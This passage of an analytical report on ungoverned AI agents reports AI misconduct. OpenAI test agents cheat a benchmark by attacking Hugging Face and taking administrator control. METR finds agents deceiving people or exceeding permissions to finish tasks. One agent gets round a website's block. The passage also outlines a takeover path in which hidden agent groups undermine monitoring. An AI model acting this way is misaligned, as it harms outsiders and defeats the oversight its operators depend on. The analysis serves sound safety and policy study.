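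A person harmed by an agent depends on its operator to notice the harm, decide to act, and stop the agent. Any of these steps can take too long. The DN42 operator took about a day to notice. Yue noticed at once but lost time getting to her computer. MJ Rathbun's operator noticed the reaction and had full control of the machine, but took no decisive step for six days. If an agent does its damage in the first few hours, as MJ Rathbun did, even a conscientious operator who checks once a day can only prevent further attacks.

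The two operators who reacted quickly were protecting their own money and email. MJ Rathbun did its operator no comparable harm, and its operator reacted slowly. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but operators clearly have more incentive to stop an agent that is harming them. Their power to stop an agent therefore protects them well, but gives much less protection to a stranger who cannot complain to the operator.

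Good security practice can make this worse. Wilson advises people to run OpenClaw on a virtual machine with strict limits on its connections, and MJ Rathbun's operator followed part of this advice. Using separate accounts and a separate machine protected the operator's private data from the agent, but it also hid the operator's identity from Shambaugh and gave the operator one less reason to keep watching the agent. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their operators and require platforms to enforce this. That would let complaints reach operators without exposing their files.

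Without such rules, people affected by an agent have to defend themselves or ask a platform for help. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, since he already understood OpenClaw and had removed much of his personal information from the internet. He spent hours writing a reply on the day of the attack. Even so, about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder. DN42's ban needed no help from the operator, but its new rule also excludes agents with careful operators.

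Real incidents support the view that hobby agents come first, whereas deliberate release and ownerless design have yet to produce a clear case of an agent beyond everyone's control. But the hobby agents didn't run for long. The DN42 agent lasted about a day after it started renting machines, and MJ Rathbun stopped within weeks. Most neglected agents probably stop when their operators remember them, run out of credit or need the computer for something else, and only those whose operators never return become abandoned.

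These are also the cases that attracted attention. Investigators found out about MJ Rathbun because it insulted a person with a blog, and about the DN42 agent because it asked a group of network engineers for help. An agent as quiet as Ruth's could go unattended for years without anyone recording it as an incident.

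## Two opposing views: every agent has an owner, and laboratories are the source that matters

Two groups of critics think that hobbyists and idealists are the wrong people to worry about. One says that every agent has an owner, because people built it, started it and failed to restrain it, and that talk of agents running free hides those people. The other accepts that agents can escape control but expects amateurs' agents to be weak and the dangerous ones to come from the companies that train the most capable models. Both cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 as evidence.

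### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet.

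METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. METR is a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. On 8 July OpenAI began a round of tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. Over the next five days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had a task that a mistake in the benchmark had made impossible. They soon worked out the hidden texts, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some noted in their reasoning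 that this was outside their task but carried on.

OpenAI says the agents ran code on Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, took administrator-level control of one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended at once. METR also warns that its records were incomplete and that it relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to analyse them.

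Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had reported the attack to the authorities without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and began to contain it. Until then OpenAI did not know about the attack, so the agents were unattended.

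### The argument that people are always responsible

Glyn Moody complains in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) that the word "rogue" treats software as a person, which makes for good headlines but obscures more important issues. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* lists the human decisions that the word leaves out. OpenAI turned off the safeguards, set tasks that had no solution (no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898), gave the agents no way to quit, and did not monitor them. The essay concedes that nobody ordered an attack on Hugging Face, but argues that a company that trains a model to break into software should expect it to do so. When an account omits these decisions, the agents seem to come from a "system from nowhere". The essay also objects to the figure of 1,200 agents because it suggests a crowd of independent actors. About 95% of the agents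 involved ran on the same research model, so the incident was largely one company's product failing repeatedly.

OpenAI did monitor the agents to some extent, but what it noticed makes its position worse. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents in an earlier run of the same test. Staff found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of that service. Staff took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs.

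The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) applies the argument to a more ordinary task. In June an OpenAI agent was collecting public figures on medical spending when an Australian government website blocked its requests. The agent tried other approaches until it got in, and it reached files that were not public. The columnist compares blaming the agent to blaming "a bullet for a shooting" and instead blames the people who set the task and its limits.

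Calling AI agents "rogue" could affect the investigations into the Hugging Face incident by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour and neglect the managers' decisions risk building the company's defence for it. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, also thinks the term helps companies escape responsibility. In Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist calls the excuse that the agent did it "responsibility laundering". The essay mainly opposes granting AI systems legal personhood, which would give that excuse a basis in law.

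The complaint about language is weaker than the complaint about responsibility. The agent at the Australian website looked for another way round an obstacle, which a bullet cannot do. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an agent's goals is justified if it helps people predict what the agent will do, just as it helps to say that a company wants to make a profit. Someone can describe the agents this way and still hold OpenAI responsible. At a panel in Washington that Keith (2026) describes in *Panel*, the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke said that lawyers are coming for the company, not the model.

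### Causing an agent, answering for it and stopping it

"Every agent has an owner" can mean that someone caused the agent to exist, that someone is answerable for what it does, or that someone can stop it. The critics mostly mean that someone is answerable, while people who worry about ungoverned agents mostly want to know whether someone can stop them.

Every agent so far exists because of something a person did. Loris Degioanni, who founded the security company Sysdig, says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task or a password. Even when one agent starts another, a person started the first. But this doesn't give anyone control over the agent now.

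Whether anyone is answerable depends on the law and on finding the right person. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and an injury caused by that failure. The Washington panel thought liability would be harder to establish when several parties had modified an open model, or when nobody had intended the harm. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that legal experts consider liability clear in some cases, but that courts have not fully tested how existing law applies to AI.

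Stopping an agent requires access to it. An operator who can be held accountable may have lost that access, while others may still have it but be beyond anyone's power to hold accountable.

| Operator | Someone caused the agent | Someone is answerable | The operator can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and in control | Yes | Yes, though courts have yet to settle how far | Yes |
| Anonymous | Yes | Only if investigators identify the operator | Yes, but victims cannot ask |
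| Locked out | Yes | Yes | No, though a host or model provider may |
| Dead | Yes | Perhaps the estate | No, though a host or model provider may |

Knowing that someone is responsible for an agent does little for its victims if they can't find out who. For five days Hugging Face could not identify its attacker, just as Scott Shambaugh could not find the operator of MJ Rathbun. Hugging Face's attacker turned out to be a famous company that came forward, but hackerbot-claw's operator never has. A famous company can also be slow to come forward. The Australian government complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell it about the intrusion.

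A victim can sue an operator who is locked out of an agent, but winning the case does not stop the agent. The threat of punishment may still deter designers from locking themselves out on purpose, as they do in the cases that Hu and Rong describe.

When the operator dies, there may be nobody left who can be held responsible for the agent or stop it. A seller who lost money to Ruth's agent might have a claim on her estate, but her daughter could not turn the agent off.

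The Truthdig essay proposes that every agent should have a publicly named "human-of-record" with an absolute right to interrupt it, and that investigators should be able to trace each of its actions back to that person. Such rules would have helped Shambaugh. But they would be unnecessary if every agent already had such an owner, and an agent whose named owner dies has no owner unless somebody takes over. The critics are right that OpenAI was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but their argument does not show that somebody can find and stop the operator of every agent.

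### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

Dean Ball distinguishes between an agent doing something nobody approved and an agent nobody can turn off. In his essay *On the Loose* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation and in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls the Hugging Face agents rogue because they entered another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval. But he does not consider them sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, which somebody could have unplugged if all else had failed. The agents did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on, as agents trying to survive a shutdown would have done.

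Ball's sovereign agents are what Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents. Such an agent need not be rogue, because it might earn the money it runs on honestly. An agent can also be ungoverned without being sovereign or rogue. For example, after Ruth's death, her agent only did what she had asked, and its host could have turned it off at any time.

Ball thinks sovereign agents are inevitable and expects their origins to vary. They may escape during a company's training or testing, break out of a commercial deployment, or be released deliberately. He says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of such agents. Some see this as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can never be unsafe. He names nobody, and many of these people may never act. Still, unlike the known launches of hostile agents, his account is direct testimony that some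 people want to give up control of an agent.

### The argument that laboratories matter most

Cotra told Patel that open models carry real risks, but that the systems to worry about most "by far" are the most capable ones at any given time. When open models can carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, she expects the leading companies' models to be able to do something worse. Agents inside an AI company are also close to a huge supply of computing power, which agents outside would have to buy or steal. If the agents inside had an employee's credentials, they might be able to start more agents there.

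In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes how this could lead to a takeover. Some agents set up a hidden group inside the company, recruit newer models as they finish training, and interfere with the monitoring that might expose them. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls both the company and the development of later models. By then, governments and armies may depend on those models. In August 2026, she expected that agents would probably be able within six months to set up a lasting hidden group. She considers the later steps plausible, but they are much more speculative.

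METR had already investigated whether agents could take the first of these steps. For its Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

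METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken extreme measures to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face agents fit this pattern, since they were trying to pass a test. But Cotra thinks they would probably have started a rogue deployment to help them cheat if they had found an easy way. Each had a fixed budget, and during the days METR studied, they lacked the permissions to launch more agents.

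Laboratories also run large numbers of agents. The tests OpenAI began on 8 July launched tens of thousands, comparable to the number of OpenClaw agents worldwide. No hobbyist could have obtained the model behind most of the attack. Organisations that test models for the laboratories can have similar accidents. Techdirt reports that an agent being evaluated by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake human identities to persuade an open-source project to accept malicious code.

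### Off switches and a laboratory's lead

People who worry more about released agents reply that a laboratory can cut the power to its own machines. OpenAI went further and withdrew the research model, so even METR could not run follow-up experiments on it. Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi K3 after its escape because it had already published the weights. Shutting down one host also does not stop a released agent that has copies on others.

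An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI took its first containment measures twelve days after the agents began using the new message board, and by then the attack was over. The agents had made little effort to hide from people, because they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Cotra says that some agents were so conspicuous when they gained administrator access to their host machines on 19 July that OpenAI quickly shut them down. More careful agents might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The off switch therefore works well against the minimal rogue deployments that METR considered possible early in the year, but less well against the hidden group that Cotra expects.

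Another reply is that a laboratory's lead does not last. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to eight months, but that lag is counted from a closed model's release, and companies use their models internally before then. Patel estimates that the best public model is about six months behind the companies' own. Together, the two lags suggest that people will be able to download a model as capable as OpenAI's research model around the middle of 2027, about a year after the attack. This is a rough estimate, and Cotra expects a slower spread, with many of the alarming abilities of today's leading models becoming commonplace in open ones "in a couple years".

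The laboratories will have more capable models by then, as Cotra says, so their own systems will probably still be the most dangerous. But an attack like the one on Hugging Face could do as much damage in 2027 as in 2026, unless the victims have used better models to strengthen their defences. People who mainly fear an AI takeover therefore have good reason to concentrate on the laboratories, while those who mainly fear many smaller attacks that nobody can call off have more reason to worry about released agents.

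A laboratory's agents could also release other agents. Cotra suggests that agents unable to copy their own weights out of a company might start open models on outside machines and instruct them to help. If the company then turned off its own agents, the outside ones could keep running without an operator, though they would be less capable than the agents that started them.

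## How many people would release an agent, judged by malware authors

The people Dean Ball has met who intend to release swarms of agents may never do so, and nobody has surveyed agent operators to find out how many would. The closest comparison is with people who released worms or computer viruses, which are similar to worms but spread by attaching themselves to other software. People have been releasing both onto strangers' computers since the 1980s, and some have explained their reasons to researchers, journalists and courts.

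### Sarah Gordon's virus writers

In the early 1990s, the popular image of a virus writer was a sociopath or a mad genius. To test this image, Sarah Gordon sent 47 virus writers a questionnaire about themselves for *The Generic Virus Writer*, a study she completed in 1994. Eighteen filled it in. Another 43 people in the virus-writing scene were willing only to talk, and three sent hostile replies.

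The questionnaire included a dilemma that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had used to study moral development. In it, a man cannot afford a drug that might save his wife's life, so he steals it. Gordon placed people's reasoning about the theft on Kohlberg's scale, which runs from fear of punishment at the bottom to self-chosen principles at the top.

Gordon described four people in detail. A 16-year-old schoolboy kept writing viruses although he felt "almost sorry" for people who caught them. An 18-year-old student admired writers whose viruses did no damage. An employed adult called virus writing pointless but still distributed viruses. Another college student had stopped writing them because he was busy and bored. The three younger people reasoned roughly as maturely as others their age, or more so, and only the adult fell below the norm. Gordon concluded that virus writers did not fit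 a single type.

Her sample was small, and people who agree to talk to a researcher may be more thoughtful than those who refuse. She also could not check whether everyone had written the viruses they claimed, though all four of her main subjects had viruses in circulation.

Gordon (1999) reports in *Virus Writers* that the ex-writer had not gone back to writing viruses. The 18-year-old had also stopped, after a user who had caught one of his viruses confronted him. Gordon expected the schoolboy to stop too, and she had lost touch with the adult. She called stopping with age "ageing out", an idea from criminology, where some researchers hold that nearly everyone commits less crime as they get older.

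Gordon found that as writers aged out of the scene, new teenagers kept arriving and making the same arguments. Some older people were joining too. In one well-known group the average age was 23 and the oldest member was 33, and she had talked to writers in their forties. She did not think people were becoming more malicious, but more people had internet access, so more malicious people did too. In the formula for the chance of a release, n had grown while p stayed much the same.

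Virus writers' motives included curiosity, politics, marking a group's territory and impressing friends. One virus carried a declaration of love to someone called Ivana. Some wrote viruses because they had been told not to, and a few believed society relied too heavily on computers and needed a shock. The UK's National Crime Agency interviewed young offenders for a 2017 report on cybercrime and also found that many cared more about the challenge and their reputation than about money.

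Gordon doubted that the law deterred many of them and thought that friends and family had more influence. But after the Melissa virus of March 1999 reached hundreds of thousands of computers and the authorities began hunting for its author, many virus writers wiped their hard drives and vowed to lie low. Other virus writers suspected a man known as VicodinES. One told Gordon that VicodinES loved to annoy people but hated destruction, and would not have released Melissa if he had known how much trouble it would cause.

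### Authors who lost control and authors who kept it

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. Accounts of his motive differ, though curiosity is the usual explanation. In the appeal against his conviction, *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit said his goal was to show that network security was inadequate. But a Cornell commission considered greater public awareness "an accidental by-product", according to Tech Insider's *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*. Morris declined to talk to the commission, so it had to guess at his motive. It suggested that the worm might have come from the "unfocused intellectual meanderings" of a hacker absorbed in his creation, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*.

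Morris did not want the worm to slow anyone's computer, so it normally skipped machines that already had a copy. But he feared that programmers would block it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh such report. He badly underestimated how often the worm would revisit the same machine. A machine revisited 70 times would have gained about ten extra copies, and many machines crashed. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The trial court gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

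In October 2005, Samy Kamkar released a worm to get more friends on MySpace, then one of the most popular websites. It copied itself from profile to profile and sent him friend requests. Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* reports that after 13 hours he had more than 2,500 new friends and another 6,400 requests. He knew the growth would be exponential but had "no idea it would proliferate so quickly". The first 200 requests surprised him, and by 2,000 he was worried. Kamkar had no control over the copies, but MySpace could remove them because they were all on its website.

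BrickerBot's anonymous author was a vigilante. In late 2016 criminals were hijacking cameras and routers with a program called Mirai, and BrickerBot permanently disabled insecure devices before anyone could use them in attacks. F5's *BrickerBot* reports the author's unverified claim to have destroyed 10 million devices, and objects that an owner might buy another insecure one. The author stopped by choice in December 2017. SC Media's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations* quotes one reason, that new threats were disappearing so quickly that researchers' warnings about them might lose credibility. The author also published the program's code, and Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices* points out that this let other people profit from it.

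Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman created Mirai to make money. They used hundreds of thousands of hijacked devices to overwhelm websites with traffic. Dark Reading's *Former Rutgers Student, Two Others Plead Guilty to Operating Mirai Botnet* reports that they offered protection to some of their own victims and tried to rent the devices to other criminals. Jha then posted the code on a criminal forum in autumn 2016. eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks* quotes his plea agreement, which gives his reason as "plausible deniability". If the police found the code on his computer, he could say that anyone might have it.

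He was soon right. Mirai's most famous attack knocked Twitter and Netflix offline that October. Prosecutors did not believe that the three men were responsible for it, according to WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing ‘botnet’*. The US Justice Department says that from December Jha and Norman infected over 100,000 more devices, mainly to commit advertising fraud.

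The US Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* accuses officers of Russian military intelligence of a series of attacks that included the NotPetya worm, and alleges that they pursued Russia's aims "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties". No court has tested the charges. According to Lawfare, the officers attacked Ukrainian banks, newspapers and electricity companies in June 2017, on the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day. The worm spread worldwide and cost three victims alone nearly $1 billion. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost its most important systems for about a week.

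| Program | Motive | Could its author stop it? | What the author chose to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris's worm | Curiosity, or exposing weak security | No | Nothing, though he made it hard for others to remove |
| MySpace worm | Popularity | No, but MySpace could | Nothing |
| BrickerBot | Vigilantism | Yes, and the author did | The code, on retiring |
| Mirai | Profit | Yes, until others had the code | Sole possession of the code |
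| NotPetya | Alleged state purpose | Unclear | Apparently, control over whom it harmed |

None of these authors gave up control because they wanted a program to be free. Morris and Kamkar had not built an off switch, and both were alarmed by what followed. Most virus writers lost control of a program by releasing it, but an agent's operator usually starts with a password and a server and has to do something more to lose them. A count of malware authors will therefore overstate the number of people who would make an agent ownerless, unless the agent is itself a worm.

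### From hobby to business

In the early 1990s, virus writers gained a reputation at most. Once large numbers of computers were permanently online, criminals could make money by controlling many of them at once, as Mirai's makers did. People still wrote viruses as a hobby for years after others had begun doing it for money. In 2005 The Register reported Gordon's view that most viruses were still written by people who enjoyed the technical challenge and had no idea of the damage, although programs such as Agobot and Bagle got the publicity.

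Criminals need to keep control of the computers they hijack because they earn nothing from one they can't control. They also rebuild when they lose control. *Personality Self-Replicators* cites the criminal program Emotet. Police from eight countries seized its servers in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. A profitable agent would probably have an equally persistent owner, who would be a problem for the police but would not leave the agent ungoverned.

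The same incentive does not apply to somebody who wants to annoy people, prove a point or damage an enemy. They may be satisfied once the program is running, and have little reason to build a way to call it back. Pranksters tend to stop as they get older, but ideologues may not. The teenagers and students in Gordon's study had practically no enemy in mind, but the adult writers consistently saw society as the enemy, and she thought they were less likely to stop.

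People who write malware for profit can still put dangerous code in the hands of others who care less about controlling it. Jha published Mirai's code to protect himself, and Kenneth Schuchman, a stranger whom The Daily Beast interviewed for *How a High School Dropout Hacked a Million Devices*, adapted it into a new program called Satori. Schuchman meant to infect devices quietly but forgot to disable Mirai's noisy scanner. When he realised that researchers would discover the security hole he was using, he "decided to just infect them all". His plea agreement put the number of infections at 100,000, but security experts thought it was at least five times that.

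### Motives for releasing an AI agent

People have reasons to release AI agents that virus writers rarely or never had. The most alarming is the wish to destroy humanity, which ChaosGPT's user claimed to have. The Center for AI Safety observed that the worst this agent could do was tweet about a bomb.

Others would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside quote Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, who asked why the smartest should not become powerful. Sutton was arguing about the long-term future and has not called for releasing an agent. No known release was motivated by succession.

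Some people have acted on the belief that AIs deserve freedom, but so far they have stopped well short of releasing one. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. He published conversations with it and told *Wired* that he had invited a lawyer to his house to talk to it. Google dismissed him, and LaMDA stayed on Google's machines. Masumori and his colleagues, who wanted an artificial agent that lived for itself, put their first version on a test network. TEE_HEE's makers, who wrote about setting a pet rock free, gave up its passwords for a week but could still turn it off.

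Artists have a similar record. Andy Ayrey launched Truth Terminal as performance art, but it needed a person's help to post. Ball's acquaintances who see a swarm of agents as performance art have apparently not released one yet. Ball says some of them are wealthy, and if so, they could pay for servers years in advance, which teenage virus writers never needed to do.

According to the Second Circuit, Morris wanted to expose poor security, and somebody might release an agent for the same reason. Researchers who study AI worms have been more careful. The Toronto group, for example, kept its worm isolated. hackerbot-claw called itself a security researcher, but it also committed thefts, so the description looks more like an excuse than a motive.

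Research, or what people call research, has come closest to producing an ungoverned agent. MJ Rathbun's operator described the agent as a social experiment and left it running for six days after it attacked Scott Shambaugh. The operator never tried to give up control and seems simply to have been curious about what would happen. Curiosity was also a common motive among the virus writers Gordon studied.

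An agent might also give people a motive to release it. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that agents could persuade or pay people to help them spread. A virus could trick someone into opening a file, but it could not answer their doubts or offer them a share of its income. This remains a prediction, since nobody has documented a person releasing an agent because the agent persuaded them to.

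Many of these motives overlap with the wish to put on a show, which ChaosGPT's user and hackerbot-claw's operator evidently had. An operator with an audience has a reason to keep watching the agent, so a stunt is less likely to become ungoverned while it is popular. The risk grows when the audience and the operator lose interest. Stunts also tend to go further than their authors expect, as Kamkar's did, and an agent that chooses its own next step is even harder for its author to predict.

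### How far the comparison holds

A virus cost its author nothing to run because its victims supplied the computers and the electricity. An agent has to pay for a model and a server, unless it steals them. The expense would keep most hobbyists from running large swarms, but it would hardly stop them from running a single agent. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that some hosts offer small servers for free. Model calls for an agent on DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost roughly six cents a day, or about $22 a year.

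Virus writers also needed nobody's consent, whereas a model provider can refuse to serve an agent. Refusing works best against people who openly want to do harm, such as ChaosGPT's user. A provider would have found little to object to in MJ Rathbun's instructions, which asked for help with scientific software. So refusals will stop fewer artists and experimenters than vandals, and almost nobody who runs an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

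The largest difference between writing a virus and starting an agent is the skill required. Gordon insisted that virtually anyone interested could learn to write a virus, but the 18-year-old she described first had to become competent in assembly language, a laborious way of programming that gives the processor one small instruction at a time. Learning took months or years, during which a teenager might find a girlfriend or a job, or meet somebody who had lost work to a virus. An agent's operator can write the instructions in plain English in an evening, so people who would have lost interest before finishing a virus may still start an agent. They may also do it alone, without the friends whose disapproval Gordon considered a better deterrent than the law.

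Gordon's figures allow a very rough estimate. In 1994 there were at most 4,500 virus writers, if a different person had written each known virus. Only about 150 of those viruses were spreading among the public, and she guessed that about 100 people had written them. The other viruses had been held back, had failed to spread or had gone only to antivirus companies.

Nobody knows how many people could have written a virus in 1994. If it was a million, about one in 10,000 released a virus that spread, and at most one in 220 wrote one at all. At those rates, between four and 180 of 40,000 OpenClaw operators would be willing to do something comparable with an agent. If only 100,000 people had the skill, the rates and the number of operators are ten times higher. These totals cover the several years in which the viruses accumulated, so the number in any one year would be smaller.

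Most of these people would not mean to give up control. If one in a hundred did, 40,000 operators would produce fewer than two ownerless agents at the lower rates and fewer than 20 at the higher ones. Both figures are far below the roughly 770 agents that would be unattended at any moment if operators neglected their agents for a week each year. Deliberate release could catch up if agents became as common as email accounts, or if the ease of starting one drew in many more people than virus writing did. With ten million operators, the same assumptions would give between ten and about 4,500 ownerless agents. That range is wide mostly because of two guesses, about how many people could write a virus in 1994 and how many of those who wrote one should count. The one-in-a-hundred share is also a guess, and the malware record is little help with it because virus writers rarely had any control to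 give up.

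## Whether agents outlast operators who disappear

Even if few operators disappear, their agents could build up over the years. Suppose that 40,000 people each run an agent and that three in a thousand die each year, roughly the American death rate for people in their forties. Their deaths would leave 120 abandoned agents a year. About ten of these would be running at any moment if each lasted a month, and 360 if each lasted three years. Other operators will lose a password, change jobs or forget about their agents, so the real number would be higher, but it would still grow in proportion to how long the agents last.

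### What ends an agent that nobody maintains

An agent needs money, valid credentials, a model, a host and software that still works. It needs all five at once, so its remaining life is the shortest of five times:

remaining life = min(money, credentials, model, host, software)

| What the agent needs | What ends it | What postpones the end |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The credit runs out or the card stops working | Automatic payment, or a cheaper model |
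| Credentials | A key expires or someone cancels it | Keys with no expiry date |
| A model | The provider retires it | A second model, or open weights on the agent's own machine |
| A host | The lease ends or the host closes the account | Rent paid in advance, or a computer at home |
| Working software | A fault that nobody repairs | Automatic restarts, or an agent that can repair itself |

Suppose an operator vanishes and leaves an agent with $600 of credit, which it spends at $5 a day. The provider will retire the agent's model in 300 days, the agent's key is valid for a year, and the operator has paid for two years of hosting. The agent stops on day 120, when the credit runs out, even though the model, key and server would all have been available for longer.

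If the account instead charges a bank card automatically, the agent runs until day 300, when the provider retires the model. If the operator has also listed a newer model from the same provider, the agent can switch to it and run until its key expires on day 365. With a key that never expires, it runs until the server lease ends after two years.

The way an operator disappears affects which limit comes first. A bank closes a dead customer's card once it learns of the death, perhaps within weeks. An operator who has lost a password still has a working card, which may keep paying for years unless they cancel it. When an employee leaves a company, the company keeps paying, and $5 a day is easy to miss in its bills. Agents may therefore run longer after a lost password or a resignation than after a death.

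Faults can happen at any time. If an agent has a 1% chance each day of a fault that stops it for good, it has about a 30% chance of reaching day 120 and a 5% chance of reaching day 300. If the daily chance is 0.1%, those figures rise to 89% and 74%. Nobody has measured the rate for unattended agents, but Masumori and colleagues had to repair some of their agents during a twelve-week experiment.

An agent can also keep running after it has stopped working properly. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an AI agent was using an expired credential. Nobody knew about the credential until systems broke, and the company took a long time to find the cause because it kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did.

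Many credentials last far longer than the work they were for. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 92% of organisations in a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, failed to replace their machine credentials every 90 days. They often feared that a new key would break systems that relied on the old one. The same caution would keep an abandoned agent's keys working. The Hacker News' *Agent AI is Coming. Are You Ready?* (2026), an article by Orchid Security, says that 40% of accounts in large organisations had outlived their authorised user. That figure covers accounts of every kind, and Orchid sells software for managing them.

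Some agents at companies have no account of their own. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes data from the security company Nudge Security on agents that employees build inside tools such as sales databases. These agents often use the credentials of the employee who built them, so they should lose access if the company closes that employee's account. But some use a connection that a whole team shares, which is likely to keep working after any one person leaves.

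### Agents that lie dormant

An abandoned agent may be active or dormant. An active agent runs on a timer or in response to events, and spends money each time. A dormant agent still has its credentials and could run again, but nothing starts it. It makes no model calls and so uses no credit, which means it may outlast an active agent with the same balance. An ungoverned agent is by definition running, so a dormant agent isn't ungoverned, but it may become so if something starts it.

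The largest published measurement suggests that most agents at companies are dormant. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks and published the results in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in the previous 180. Nineteen per cent of the agents examined used keys that never expired.

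Arrakis sells security for agents and measured only its own customers, who may not be typical. An agent that prepares a quarterly report can also go 60 days without running even though nobody has forgotten it. It should not go 180 days, so the 44% is better evidence of neglect than the 76%.

About a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts a program when it receives a message, with no way to check who sent it. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent, which would then run with whatever access its stored credentials gave it. If "dormant" here means 60 days without a run, about 19% of all enabled agents were both dormant and exposed in this way. Neglect may not have caused the weakness, however, since 22.9% of all agents examined had at least one trigger without proper security.

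A second company, Token Security, found a similar pattern with a different measure. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), its chief executive discusses the finding that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots", which can use outside tools and data, had never been used since their creation but still had working credentials. He says that organisations treat such agents as "disposable productivity experiments" and that business staff often build them without the security team. Token Security also sells a remedy, but both companies' figures suggest that people abandon far more agents than they leave running.

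### How long agents kept posting on Moltbook

University researchers have tracked agents' activity on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) followed the site for its first 40 days and found that 92.7% of 53,809 agents stopped posting within that time. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that the number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week and then fell to less than a tenth of that.

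*Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports an even faster decline. Half of the 15,082 accounts it examined had less than two and a half minutes between their first and last recorded actions, and only 13.1% were still active after 72 hours. But the study covered a short period, so accounts that joined near the end could be observed only briefly. The average time between first and last action was 85 hours for the earliest accounts and 0.7 hours for the latest.

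A longer record shows that a minority of agents persisted. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) covers posts and comments by 181,585 agents between late January and mid-June. It classes 30,076 of them, about one in six, as running on a regular schedule. To qualify, an agent needed an account at least 15 days old and at least ten posts or comments, with no more than one gap of over a week between them.

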